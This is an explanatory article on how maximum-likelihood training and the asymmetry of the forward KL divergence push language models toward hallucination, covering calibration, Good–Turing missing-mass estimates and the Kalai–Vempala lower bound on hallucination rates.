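# Mass-covering maximum likelihood and the pressure on language models to hallucinate

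## What are language models trained to do, and what is a hallucination?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers fit it to a huge collection of writing by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, which means they adjust the program to make that collection as probable as possible. After some further training, chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their answers by drawing words according to the model's probabilities. Some of these answers contain hallucinations, which are false statements that sound right. Maximum likelihood may be part of the cause. A model's score drops sharply when it gives almost no probability to something people wrote, but hardly at all when it gives a little probability to something untrue. Training therefore pushes the model to cover whatever somebody might plausibly write, while a person who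 asks a question wants only what is true.

### A probability for every text

The units of a language model are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. No program could store a probability for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^470 different texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calculates. The model therefore works one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

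q(w₁ w₂ w₃) = q(w₁) × q(w₂ | w₁) × q(w₃ | w₁ w₂)

Here q is the model and the vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact, because any distribution over whole texts can be factored this way. A high probability means that a text is typical of the language, not that it is correct. A clumsy or false sentence has a small probability, but seldom zero.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model uses maximum likelihood to learn the distribution of language in a large body of text, the corpus. Post-training then refines the resulting base model by fine-tuning on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, often with the aim of making it hallucinate less. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat the two stages separately because they think falsehoods arise in pretraining and survive post-training for different reasons.

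### The loss and what it measures

To fit the model, developers need a single number that measures how badly it predicts text. They usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each word that actually occurred. Suppose the corpus contains the three words "the cat sat", and the model assigned a probability of 0.2 to "the" as the opening word, 0.05 to "cat" after "the", and 0.5 to "sat" after "the cat". With natural logarithms, the losses for the three words are 1.61, 3.00 and 0.69, which add up to 5.30, or an average of 1.77 per word. The total is also minus the logarithm of 0.005, the product of the three probabilities, so adding the losses word by word is the same as scoring the whole text at once. If the model had assigned "cat" a probability of 0.1, the total would have been 0.69 lower. The loss for "cat" doesn't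 depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among "dog", "moon" and all the other words.

To lower this loss, the training program repeatedly computes it on a small random batch of text and adjusts the model's billions of adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it. Minus the logarithm of a probability falls as the probability rises, so the loss is smallest when the model assigns the corpus the highest probability. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same as maximising likelihood.

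A short piece of algebra shows what the procedure is really minimising. Write p(x) for the frequency of a text x in the data and q(x) for the probability the model gives it. The average loss is −Σ p(x) log q(x). Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits it in two:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL(p||q)

The entropy is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict with certainty what a writer will put next. KL(p||q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using q in place of p, and it is zero only when the two are the same. In an invented example, the word after "tuna" is "sandwich" 60 per cent of the time, "salad" 30 per cent and "steak" 10 per cent, while the model gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The entropy is then 0.898 and the cross-entropy is 0.938,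 so the divergence is 0.040.

Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so it can only shrink KL(p||q). Statisticians call this the forward KL because it averages over the data. The reverse KL, KL(q||p), averages over the model's outputs and is 0.047 in the tuna example. The two values are close here, but they can differ greatly when one distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under the other.

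A computer can calculate the average only over the corpus, which is a finite sample, but developers care about the distribution of language that the sample came from. Aboulalaâ distinguishes the two and asks why one should not simply use the corpus frequencies as the model. They would give the lowest possible training loss, but they would also give probability zero to every passage absent from the corpus, so the model could only recite. A neural network avoids this because it represents similar contexts in similar ways, so an observation in one context carries over to contexts that never occurred in training. This lets the network write new true sentences, but it also causes the network to give some probability to new false ones.

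### Turning probabilities into text

After training, the model gives a list of token probabilities at each step, and a rule picks one token from the list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart, without aiming, at a line divided into one piece per token, with each piece's length proportional to the token's probability. The token whose piece the dart hits is the one written down. A token with a probability of 0.45 may be the most probable, but sampling will still pick a different one about 55 times in a hundred. If the most probable token has that probability at each of ten steps, sampling will pick it at all ten about once in 3,000 attempts.

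Greedy decoding tends to produce flat text that falls into loops. With plain sampling, if the thousands of very unlikely tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly include one, and the rest of the answer will build on that mistake. Chatbots in 2026 mostly sample with two adjustments. A "temperature" setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and "top-p" truncation discards the least likely tokens before the draw. Truncation removes words that would look odd in the sentence, but it can leave in a wrong date because the date looks normal there.

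The same list of probabilities can therefore be used to predict text that someone else is writing or to generate text from scratch. Models for the two purposes are mathematically the same, but Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, observe that the purposes have "different desiderata". Their example is a sentence that begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" and gives glowing reviews as the reason.

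Suppose a friend of Alexa's is typing a message about her lunch on a phone. After "tuna", the keyboard should suggest "sandwich". The friend knows what Alexa ate and only wants to save keystrokes, so a wrong suggestion does no harm. If the model instead writes the whole sentence itself, it names a person, a food, a place, a day and a motive. Nearly every such combination describes a lunch that nobody had, so the sentence is almost surely false as a report, even though it is a good prediction of the kind of thing people write. The model also could not have worked out the truth from the rest of its training text. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, because no rule determines them, and contrast them with systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

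The typist supplies the truth in the first use, but nobody does in the second. The cross-entropy loss cannot make up for this, because it compares the model's probabilities with text and has no term that depends on whether the text is true.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which is how most people now use the word. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's history. Researchers in machine translation first applied it to translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Work on summarisation extended it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The word later came to mean any factual error.

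The older and newer senses can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model whose prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Somebody who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while somebody who works on factual questions might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone judging whether an answer is a hallucination should state what the model's claims must agree with and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

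For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish two kinds of hallucination. A statement may contradict the prompt, as when a model summarises an article about a company that missed its forecasts and reports that the company beat them. Or it may contradict facts about the world, as when a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Many papers call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, but they define "extrinsic" differently. Kalai and colleagues apply it to statements that contradict the training data or reality, while older surveys applied it to statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts, some of which are true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses "hallucination" only for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and classes errors about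 the world under "factuality".

The mathematical work on pretraining uses "hallucination" in the broad sense of a plausible falsehood, and deals mainly with falsehoods about the world. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since a contradiction that can be detected by comparing the output with the document can be filtered out. Checking the report of Alexa's lunch, however, requires knowing what she ate.

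A model can also abstain, which means giving a response that makes no claim about the answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" in November 2025. None abstained, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

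Some researchers define abstention more broadly. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) includes refusals on grounds of possible harm, and it counts disclaiming knowledge and then guessing anyway as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that have no direct answer, also accepts a response that points out what is wrong with the question. A base model assigns a probability to an abstention as it does to any other text. Kalai and Vempala remark that such a model is unlikely to stop halfway through a claim and admit that it doesn't know, because the people who wrote its training text rarely did so.

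### Calibration, and errors without bad data

The theory also needs calibration, a notion from weather forecasting that the statistician Philip Dawid introduced in 1982. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she announces a 30 per cent chance of rain, on about 80 per cent of the days for which she announces 80 per cent, and so on. This is a weak requirement, because she can meet it by announcing the annual average frequency of rain every morning, which doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

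The simplest version of calibration for a language model concerns the next token. When the model gives a token a probability of 0.6, that token should follow about 60 per cent of the time. Training with cross-entropy encourages this, because the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. But these probabilities are only about which token comes next, and Aboulalaâ stresses that calibration about tokens implies nothing about whether the resulting assertion is true. As Kalai and Vempala note, the old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were naturally calibrated in this sense but produced mostly gibberish. Their theorem therefore uses a version of calibration that applies to the facts a text states, whatever the wording.

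Some hallucinations are errors copied from the training text, since large corpora contain mistakes, myths and out-of-date claims. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out", and cleaner data would reduce it. They also make the more surprising claim that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true.

A model that perfectly matched the distribution of error-free text would never state a falsehood, because that distribution gives falsehoods a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 article, but such a match would take unlimited data, and their argument concerns large, finite corpora. An autocomplete system trained on clean text should spell correctly, because spellings recur and follow patterns. But if it has to finish the sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" and that birthday is missing from the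 corpus, it may well supply a date anyway. How often a calibrated model must invent facts of this kind depends on how many of them its corpus mentions only once. The asymmetry of the forward KL helps explain why the wrong dates receive any probability at all.

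## Why does maximum likelihood spread probability over every plausible continuation?

The forward KL penalizes a model heavily for missing something people write and only lightly for adding something they never write. This mass-covering behaviour is the usual explanation of why language models spread their probability so widely, but it is incomplete. The asymmetry matters only when something keeps the model from matching the text perfectly, since a perfect match to error-free text has the lowest possible forward KL and contains no falsehoods.

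### The two directions, term by term

Written out as sums over all texts x, the two divergences are

forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

Each text contributes one term to each sum. For a text that makes up 1 per cent of the data, the term in the forward KL is 0.01 × log(0.01/q), which grows by 0.023 every time q becomes ten times smaller. The term has no upper limit and is infinite if q is zero. A text that never occurs in the data has a p of zero, so its forward term is zero whatever probability the model gives it.

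The reverse KL swaps the roles of the model and the data, so a text that the model never writes adds nothing to the sum, however common it is in the data. But the sum becomes infinite if the model sometimes writes a text that people never write. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, therefore call the forward direction "zero-avoiding" and the reverse direction "zero-forcing". The reverse direction is more commonly called mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution, such as one very common answer or a group of similar ones.

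The forward KL penalizes probability on a false sentence only through the probability taken from true ones. Aboulalaâ describes it as putting no penalty at all on probability that the model gives to texts outside the corpus. This is right about the single term but not about the sum, because a model's probabilities must add up to one. Giving probability to a false sentence takes it from other sentences, and if some of those are true, their terms grow. The penalty is the same whichever false sentence receives the probability, since the logarithmic loss depends only on the probability of what actually occurred. Aboulalaâ notes that, apart from rescaling, no other scoring rule has this property and is also lowest on average only when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

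### What a falsehood costs

Suppose a model matches the data perfectly, and we then move 10 per cent of its probability to falsehoods, taking the same proportion from every true text. Each true text then has nine tenths of its former probability, so the loss on each rises by log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

Suppose instead that we cut the probability of one true continuation, which has a frequency of 1 per cent, to one in a million, and share the freed probability among the other true continuations. Its term in the loss rises by 0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001), or 0.092. The others each become about 1 per cent more probable, which lowers the loss by 0.010. Overall, the loss rises by 0.082 nats.

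| Change to a perfect model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Move 10% of all probability to falsehoods | 0.105 | infinite |
| Cut a true continuation from 1% to one in a million | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Cut the same continuation to zero | infinite | 0.010 |

The training loss is therefore about the same for a model that writes a falsehood in one answer out of ten as for a model that writes only true things but gives a probability of one in a million to a continuation that writers use one time in a hundred. Most people who ask questions would hardly notice that the second model almost never uses that continuation, but someone using the model to predict what others will write would notice that the continuation appears far more often than predicted.

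The loss also rises slowly as a model gives more probability to falsehoods. If they take a share f of the probability, the loss rises by −log(1 − f), which is 0.69 nats when half of the output is false and 4.61 nats when 99 per cent is. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, make this point about models of images. They imagine a mixture that draws from a very good model 1 per cent of the time and produces pure noise the other 99 per cent. The mixture's log-likelihood on a real image is at most 4.61 nats worse than the good model's. Even on images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats.

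The same arithmetic applies to text. If a mixture model selects sense or noise once per text, its extra loss is at most 4.61 nats for the whole text, or less than 0.005 nats per token over a thousand tokens. If a model gives 10 per cent of its probability to bad tokens at every step, its extra loss is 0.105 nats per token, or 105 nats over the same thousand. Training therefore has a strong effect on faults that can occur at any word, such as bad grammar, but correcting a wrong date at one point in a long text lowers the average loss very little.

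None of this explains why a model should give any probability to falsehoods, since doing so leaves less for other continuations. A model spreads its probability because people write different things in the same situation, because the model may be too simple to fit what they write, and because the corpus leaves some questions open. Discussions of mass-covering often fail to separate these causes, although only the last two produce falsehoods.

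### Text varies

People can finish the same sentence in many ways. "Marie Curie was born in" may continue with "Warsaw", "Poland", "1867" or "what was then the Russian Empire", and all of these are true. Aboulalaâ gives this as the reason a language model needs a probability distribution. A program that had to name a single continuation would have to choose arbitrarily and would incur a penalty whenever a writer chose another.

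If the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in the data, both divergences are zero. The probability is still spread out, but every sample is something a person might have written, and it is true if the corpus is true. A wide distribution is therefore not by itself a sign of error, because one model can assign the same probabilities to four true endings that another assigns to four guesses.

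Varied text can introduce falsehoods only if the corpus contains them. Training with the reverse KL would not remove these copied errors either, because it compares the model with the text rather than with the facts.

### Models too simple for the data

Suppose the only valid outputs are "New York" and "Los Angeles", and each makes up half of the data. The model must choose the two words independently, with one probability for "New" against "Los" and another for "York" against "Angeles". No values of these two probabilities reproduce the data.

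Under maximum likelihood, the logarithm turns the product of the two word probabilities into a sum, so each term can be optimised separately. In the data, half of the first words are "New" and half of the second words are "York", so the best probability for each is one half. The model then writes "New York", "New Angeles", "Los York" and "Los Angeles" a quarter of the time each. Half of its outputs are cities that don't exist, and its forward KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

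Committing to one city makes the model invent fewer cities but raises its forward KL. If it chooses "New" and "York" with a probability of 0.99 each, it writes "New York" 98 per cent of the time and an invented city only 2 per cent of the time. But it then gives "Los Angeles" a probability of one in ten thousand, which raises its forward KL to 3.92. If it always writes "New York", the forward KL is infinite.

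Minimizing the reverse KL has the opposite result. The reverse KL is infinite if the model puts any probability on "New Angeles" or "Los York", so it is finite only when the model always produces "New York" or always produces "Los Angeles". It equals 0.693 nats in both cases. The model then never invents a city, but it also never produces one of the two real ones.

Machine translation researchers met this problem when they tried to speed up their systems by producing all the words of a sentence at once. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares such a system to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others have chosen. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and a system that allows both must also allow "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* (2022) compares two such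 models. One matches the frequency of each word exactly and so has the higher likelihood, but it mixes up two sentences. The other keeps one real sentence intact, with "no" followed by "problem" rather than "course".

The problem has returned with diffusion language models, which start from a text of blanks and can fill in several at once. In an example from *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the prompt says that the answer is either Harry Potter or Star Wars, and choosing each word independently makes "Harry Wars" the most likely result. More accurate probabilities for the individual words cannot fix this, because the error comes from multiplying them. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that taking the most probable word in each position doesn't fix it either, since those words may not belong together.

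Statisticians usually illustrate mass-covering with curves, where it has the same cause. Theis and colleagues fit a single bell curve to data that form several clusters. The maximum-likelihood curve gives no data point an extremely small probability, but it does so by putting a great deal of probability where there are no data. They also fit the curve by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. That curve fits one cluster well and ignores the rest of the data. For example, if half of the data lie around −3 and half around +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum-likelihood bell curve peaks at 0, where it is 28 times as high as the true distribution.

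Most chatbots avoid the two-city model's weakness because they write one token at a time, and the probabilities for the second word depend on the first. They can therefore follow "New" with "York" and "Los" with "Angeles". Real networks still have subtler limits. Aboulalaâ assumes that the true distribution of language lies outside the set of distributions a given network can represent. If so, even unlimited data would lead only to the distribution in that set with the lowest forward KL.

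The effect of limited model size is easiest to see in distillation, where a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher). *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) uses a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students as small as 77 million. The usual method minimises the forward KL from teacher to student, which requires the student to cover every token the teacher might use. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a student too small to do this accurately may give probability to tokens the teacher considers unlikely, and so hallucinate. They expect this mainly when the student is much smaller than the teacher and generates text by sampling. The argument is weaker for the largest models, because they can represent more of the dependencies between words and so blur fewer of them together.

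### Facts the corpus leaves out

A larger network does not help a model complete "was born on" for a man whose date of birth is missing from the corpus. He has one birthday, and a fully informed model would give that date a probability of 1. But the network has learned from sentences about other people only that a date comes next and that birthdays fall on every day of the year, so it spreads probability across those dates.

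A model that gives each of the 365 dates the same probability has a loss of log 365, or 5.90 nats, whichever date is right. Suppose the model instead puts half of its probability on 14 March and spreads the rest evenly. Its loss is 0.69 in the one case in 365 where the man was born on 14 March, and 6.59 otherwise. The average is 6.57, which is worse than the even spread. With 90 per cent on 14 March the average rises to 8.18, and with complete certainty it is infinite. The even spread is the best forecast, apart from small corrections for seasonal differences in births and for leap years.

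The missing man's birthday is not in the corpus, so training cannot compute this loss for him, and the network learns from other people's birthdays instead. When a person's birthday first appears, the network cannot predict the date from earlier text, and across many such cases the loss is lowest if it spreads its probability over the year. The network can learn a birthday that appears many times, but for someone whose birthday never appears, it has only this general pattern.

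The model's forecast is calibrated, because it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each date is right once in 365 cases. But if the program writes a date drawn from this distribution, the date is wrong 364 times in 365. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because in a nearly even distribution the most probable date is almost as likely to be wrong as any other. The model could avoid the error only by writing something other than a date.

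The true distribution for this man has only one mode, and the model covers the other 364 dates because the corpus doesn't rule them out. This differs from mass-covering in which the model covers many modes of the true distribution. More generally, when several distributions could be the true one, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is their average, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. That average can be very wide even if every candidate puts all its probability on a single point.

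Splitting cross-entropy into entropy and divergence separates this kind of spread from the harmless kind. The sentence about Marie Curie has many true endings, so even a perfect model has some loss on it. That loss is all entropy, and further training could not reduce it. The missing birthday has only one correct answer, so the entropy is zero and the 5.90 nats of loss are all divergence, which one more sentence in the corpus might remove. However, the loss on a single token is one number and does not show which part it came from.

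### When both directions agree

Theis and colleagues point out that nearly all the usual training objectives lead to the same result if the model can represent the true distribution and the data are unlimited. Popular accounts of mass-covering tend to leave this out. With the two-city data, minimizing either the forward or the reverse KL would give a perfect model if the model could choose its second word based on the first.

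The condition on the model rules out the invented cities, and the condition on the data rules out the invented birthdays, because an unlimited corpus would eventually state every birthday. The spread that comes from varied text remains under both conditions, but it is harmless. So the asymmetry of the forward KL determines which errors a model makes when it can't avoid error, but doesn't create them. Maximum likelihood favors spreading probability too widely over leaving out a plausible continuation.

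This matters for current language models because their networks are very large, while their data, though enormous, are finite. Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem about how often a calibrated model must err for lack of data.

### Huszár's argument against likelihood

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) makes the best-known case for blaming the training objective. At the time, the leading text generators were recurrent networks, the predecessors of today's transformers. These networks often began a sentence well and then drifted into nonsense. In training they had only continued text written by people, but in use they had to continue their own, and they seldom recovered after one unlikely word.

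Scheduled sampling, a popular remedy at the time, replaced some of the words in the training text with words drawn from the model. Huszár showed that its training objective has the wrong minimum even with unlimited data. In the two-city example, if the training sentence is "New York" and the model has drawn "Los" as its first word, the procedure still trains it to put "York" next. When every first word comes from the model, the second word in the training text is unrelated to it, so the best strategy is to choose the two words independently. The model then learns to write "Los York" a quarter of the time, even though it could have learned to write only real cities.

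Huszár concluded that the underlying fault was using likelihood to train models whose only purpose is to produce realistic samples. People judge such a model by whether its samples seem natural. Huszár assumes that a sample seems less natural the more it surprises the judge, and that the judge's expectations match the true distribution p. The model should then minimise the average of −log p(x) over its own outputs. This alone would reward a model that always writes the single most likely text, so he adds a term that rewards variety, which gives the reverse KL. *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reasoning to language models, arguing that training minimises the forward KL while human evaluation and metrics measure something closer to the reverse.

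The mixture of good text and noise shows why likelihood suits prediction better than generation. Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture can predict very well when somebody else supplies the beginning. Suppose its good component gives each token of real text ten times the probability that its noise component does. Before the first token, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the noise component. After four tokens of real text, they are about 100 to 1 in favour of the good one, so the mixture's next suggestion will be sensible. A phone keyboard could use this model with hardly any loss of quality, but the model would produce noise 99 times in 100 if it had to write by itself.

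Huszár's argument can explain hallucination in language models when the model is too simple for the data, as with the two cities. On varied text it makes no difference, because both directions lead to the same model. Huszár says that the two directions produce different kinds of errors under severe misspecification, when the model cannot come close to representing the truth.

For facts missing from the corpus, his argument is weakened by its own assumptions. His judge assesses whether a sample looks natural, and a false birthday looks as natural as the true one to a judge who doesn't know the man. All 365 dates would satisfy this judge equally, so minimising the reverse KL against the judge's expectations gives the same even spread as maximum likelihood. It could do better only if the judge knew the birthday.

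Unlike Huszár, Ji and colleagues think that training should capture every mode in the data and that decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, should select the good outputs. Their decoding method therefore minimises the reverse KL between the distribution it samples from and the trained model's distribution, while matching human writing on measures such as repetition and coherence. They regard truncation as a rough way of doing the same thing. Neither method can pick out the correct date in the birthday example, because the trained model gives all the dates about the same probability.

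A mode-seeking objective could still help if the model had something safe to write instead. Suppose that people who write about this man's birthday give the correct date 99 per cent of the time, say that they don't know it 1 per cent of the time, and give a wrong date once in a million. There are 365 versions of this distribution, one for each possible birthday, and the model has no information about which is true. The forecast with the lowest average forward KL is the plain average of the 365. It abstains in 1 per cent of its answers and states a false date in almost 99 per cent. The forecast with the lowest average reverse KL abstains in all but about one in 9,500 answers, because "I don't know" is the only answer with a reasonable probability in every version.

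Nobody can compute the reverse KL from a corpus alone, because it requires the value of p for whatever the model writes, and a corpus supplies only examples of what people wrote. Huszár calls his ideal objective impractical for the same reason. If we substitute corpus frequencies for p, every sentence missing from the corpus has a frequency of zero, and the reverse KL is infinite for any model that might write one.

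## Why must a calibrated model invent facts of the kind it has seen only once?

How often a model has to guess at facts like a missing birthday depends on how much its corpus leaves out, and nobody can list the missing facts. Kalai and Vempala (STOC 2024) instead count the facts that the corpus mentions exactly once. By their theorem, if a fifth of the training documents contain such a fact, a well-calibrated model must write falsehoods almost a fifth of the time. They wanted a rate because any model that gives every text some probability will eventually write something false, which would not matter if it happened only once in a billion documents.

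### The setting

Kalai and Vempala deliberately make the model's task easy, to rule out bad data and trick questions as causes of the remaining errors. Each document states at most one "factoid", their word for a plausible piece of information that may be true or false. Different wordings of the same claim count as one factoid. Every factoid in the training documents is true, and the documents are drawn independently from a single fixed source. The model then writes documents without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is the share that state a false factoid. Kalai and colleagues later added prompts and abstentions.

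Real corpora contain errors and duplicates, and the world they describe changes. Kalai and Vempala concede that some differences from their ideal setting might help the model. For example, a real document usually contains many facts, which could make models err less than the theorem requires.

In the basic version of the theorem, a factoid counts as true if the source has any chance of producing it. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give the example of a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia. By this definition, the model hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a correct one. Kalai and Vempala remark that one could instead specify the true factoids separately, which would complicate the notation but leave the result unchanged.

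For any particular source, somebody could write a program that has all of that source's facts built in and never errs. To account for this, Kalai and Vempala assume that the source is chosen at random from many possible ones, and that the learning program learns about it only from the training documents. For any learning program, their bound then holds in nearly all such draws, whatever the program's architecture and whether it writes one token at a time or a whole document at once.

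### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source will state a fact absent from the training documents. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose ten documents each state one person's birthday. Four give Ana's, three give Boris's, and Chen's, Dina's and Emil's appear once each. Three of the ten documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 0.3. This is also the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that an eleventh document gives a birthday the first ten do not.

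We can see why this works by removing each document in turn and checking whether the other nine contain its fact. They do for the seven documents about Ana or Boris, but not for the three about Chen, Dina and Emil. Since all the documents come from the same source, the eleventh should have about a three in ten chance of stating a fact that the first ten don't contain.

The algebra is short. If a fact has probability p, all n documents omit it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and exactly one document contains it with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up over all facts gives

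expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

expected singleton rate = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The two totals differ by at most 1/n. The estimate from a single sample can be further off, and it is very rough with ten documents. With a million documents, a bound that Kalai and Vempala quote puts the singleton rate within 0.0074 of the missing mass in at least 99 samples out of 100, whatever the distribution of the facts.

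The singleton rate is a share of documents rather than of distinct facts. In the example, three of the five birthdays appear only once, but the rate is 30 per cent, not 60.

### Calibration for facts

To check whether a model is calibrated about facts, put all the factoids to which it gives the same probability into one group. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average of the factoids' true frequencies in the source. Here is an invented world with only four factoids, of which D is false:

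| Factoid | True frequency | Calibrated model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D (false) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The calibrated model gives A and B a probability of 0.40 each, the average of 0.50 and 0.30, and gives C and D 0.10 each, the average of 0.20 and zero. D, which is false, therefore appears in 10 per cent of its documents. Calibration requires the model to give C and D a total of 0.20, but does not require it to give more of that to the true one.

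The cautious model groups the factoids in the same way but gives C and D less than their average, so it generates the falsehood half as often as the calibrated model. Kalai and Vempala measure its miscalibration by the total variation distance between the model and the averaged true distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Each of the four differences is 0.05, so the miscalibration is 0.10. This distance also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of factoids. Here, the model gives A and B together 0.90, and the averaged distribution gives them 0.80.

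A model that matches the source perfectly is calibrated, but so is one that gives every factoid the same probability and is therefore nearly always wrong. Kalai and Vempala see an advantage in such a weak requirement, because a program can be calibrated without any information but may never be able to match the source.

A model rarely gives two factoids exactly the same probability. If factoids were grouped by exact probability, almost every one would form its own group, and a model would count as calibrated only if its probabilities matched the true ones perfectly. Kalai and Vempala therefore sort the factoids by probability and divide them into bins that each hold about the same share of the model's output. Their bound holds for any number of bins. They admit that miscalibration in this sense may be impossible to compute for many models, because there are an enormous number of ways to state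 the same fact.

A low training loss does not by itself force a model to hallucinate, so the theorem could not be based on loss alone. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" in 99 per cent of its documents and uses an ordinary language model to write the rest. It hallucinates less than 1 per cent of the time, and its loss is only slightly higher than the ordinary model's, as with the mixture of good text and noise. But if most documents in the source state a fact, this model is badly miscalibrated.

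The theorem assumes that a model is calibrated, not that it was trained by maximum likelihood. The two are connected because, as Kalai and Vempala note, simple adjustments can calibrate any predictor and also reduce its cross-entropy. A miscalibrated model has therefore not reached the lowest loss available to it.

### Few truths and no clues

The theorem needs two further assumptions, which Kalai and Vempala call sparsity and regularity. Sparsity means that there are far more false factoids than true ones. Without it, guessing could work well, since a model that picked unseen factoids at random would be right half the time if half of them were true. Lunches are sparse because, with 1,000 foods and 1,000 restaurants, each person's lunch on a given day has one true description and 999,999 false ones.

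Regularity means that the corpus contains no clues about which unseen factoids are true. Its first part, "regular facts", requires every unseen factoid to have the same chance of being true, given the corpus. This fails if Alexa Wilkins eats the same sandwich at Salumeria every Tuesday, because a model could then correctly report a lunch it has never read about. Kalai and Vempala exclude people with such predictable habits. The second part, "regular probabilities", requires every unseen factoid to have the same expected frequency in the source. This rules out cases where one particular unseen fact is likely to be very common.

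Even the lunch example violates perfect regularity. Once the corpus includes what Alexa ate on Tuesday, every other description of that lunch is certainly false, while each description of an unreported lunch still has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version in which an unseen factoid can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average unseen factoid. This multiplies the sparsity term in the bound by r. If the corpus omits half of the lunches, r is about 2, and doubling the term hardly matters when only one description in a million is true.

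### The bound

Under these assumptions, and with n training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The 99 per cent is a probability over the random draw of the source and the training documents, not over the model's answers. Suppose there are a million documents, a fifth of them state a fact found nowhere else in the corpus, the model's miscalibration is 0.02, and there is one fact for every million possible hallucinations.

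| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.2000 |
| Miscalibration | −0.0200 |
| 300 × one in a million | −0.0003 |
| 7 ÷ √1,000,000 | −0.0070 |
| Lowest possible hallucination rate | 0.1727 |

At least 17.3 per cent of the model's documents must therefore state something false, although the model never saw a false document in training.

For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the constant 300 becomes 3/δ and the 7 becomes √(6 ln(6/δ)). At 99 per cent confidence, the second expression is about 6.2, which is rounded up to 7. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem on small models and on fine-tuned larger ones. They call the last two terms negligible for realistic amounts of data, which leaves the singleton rate and the miscalibration.

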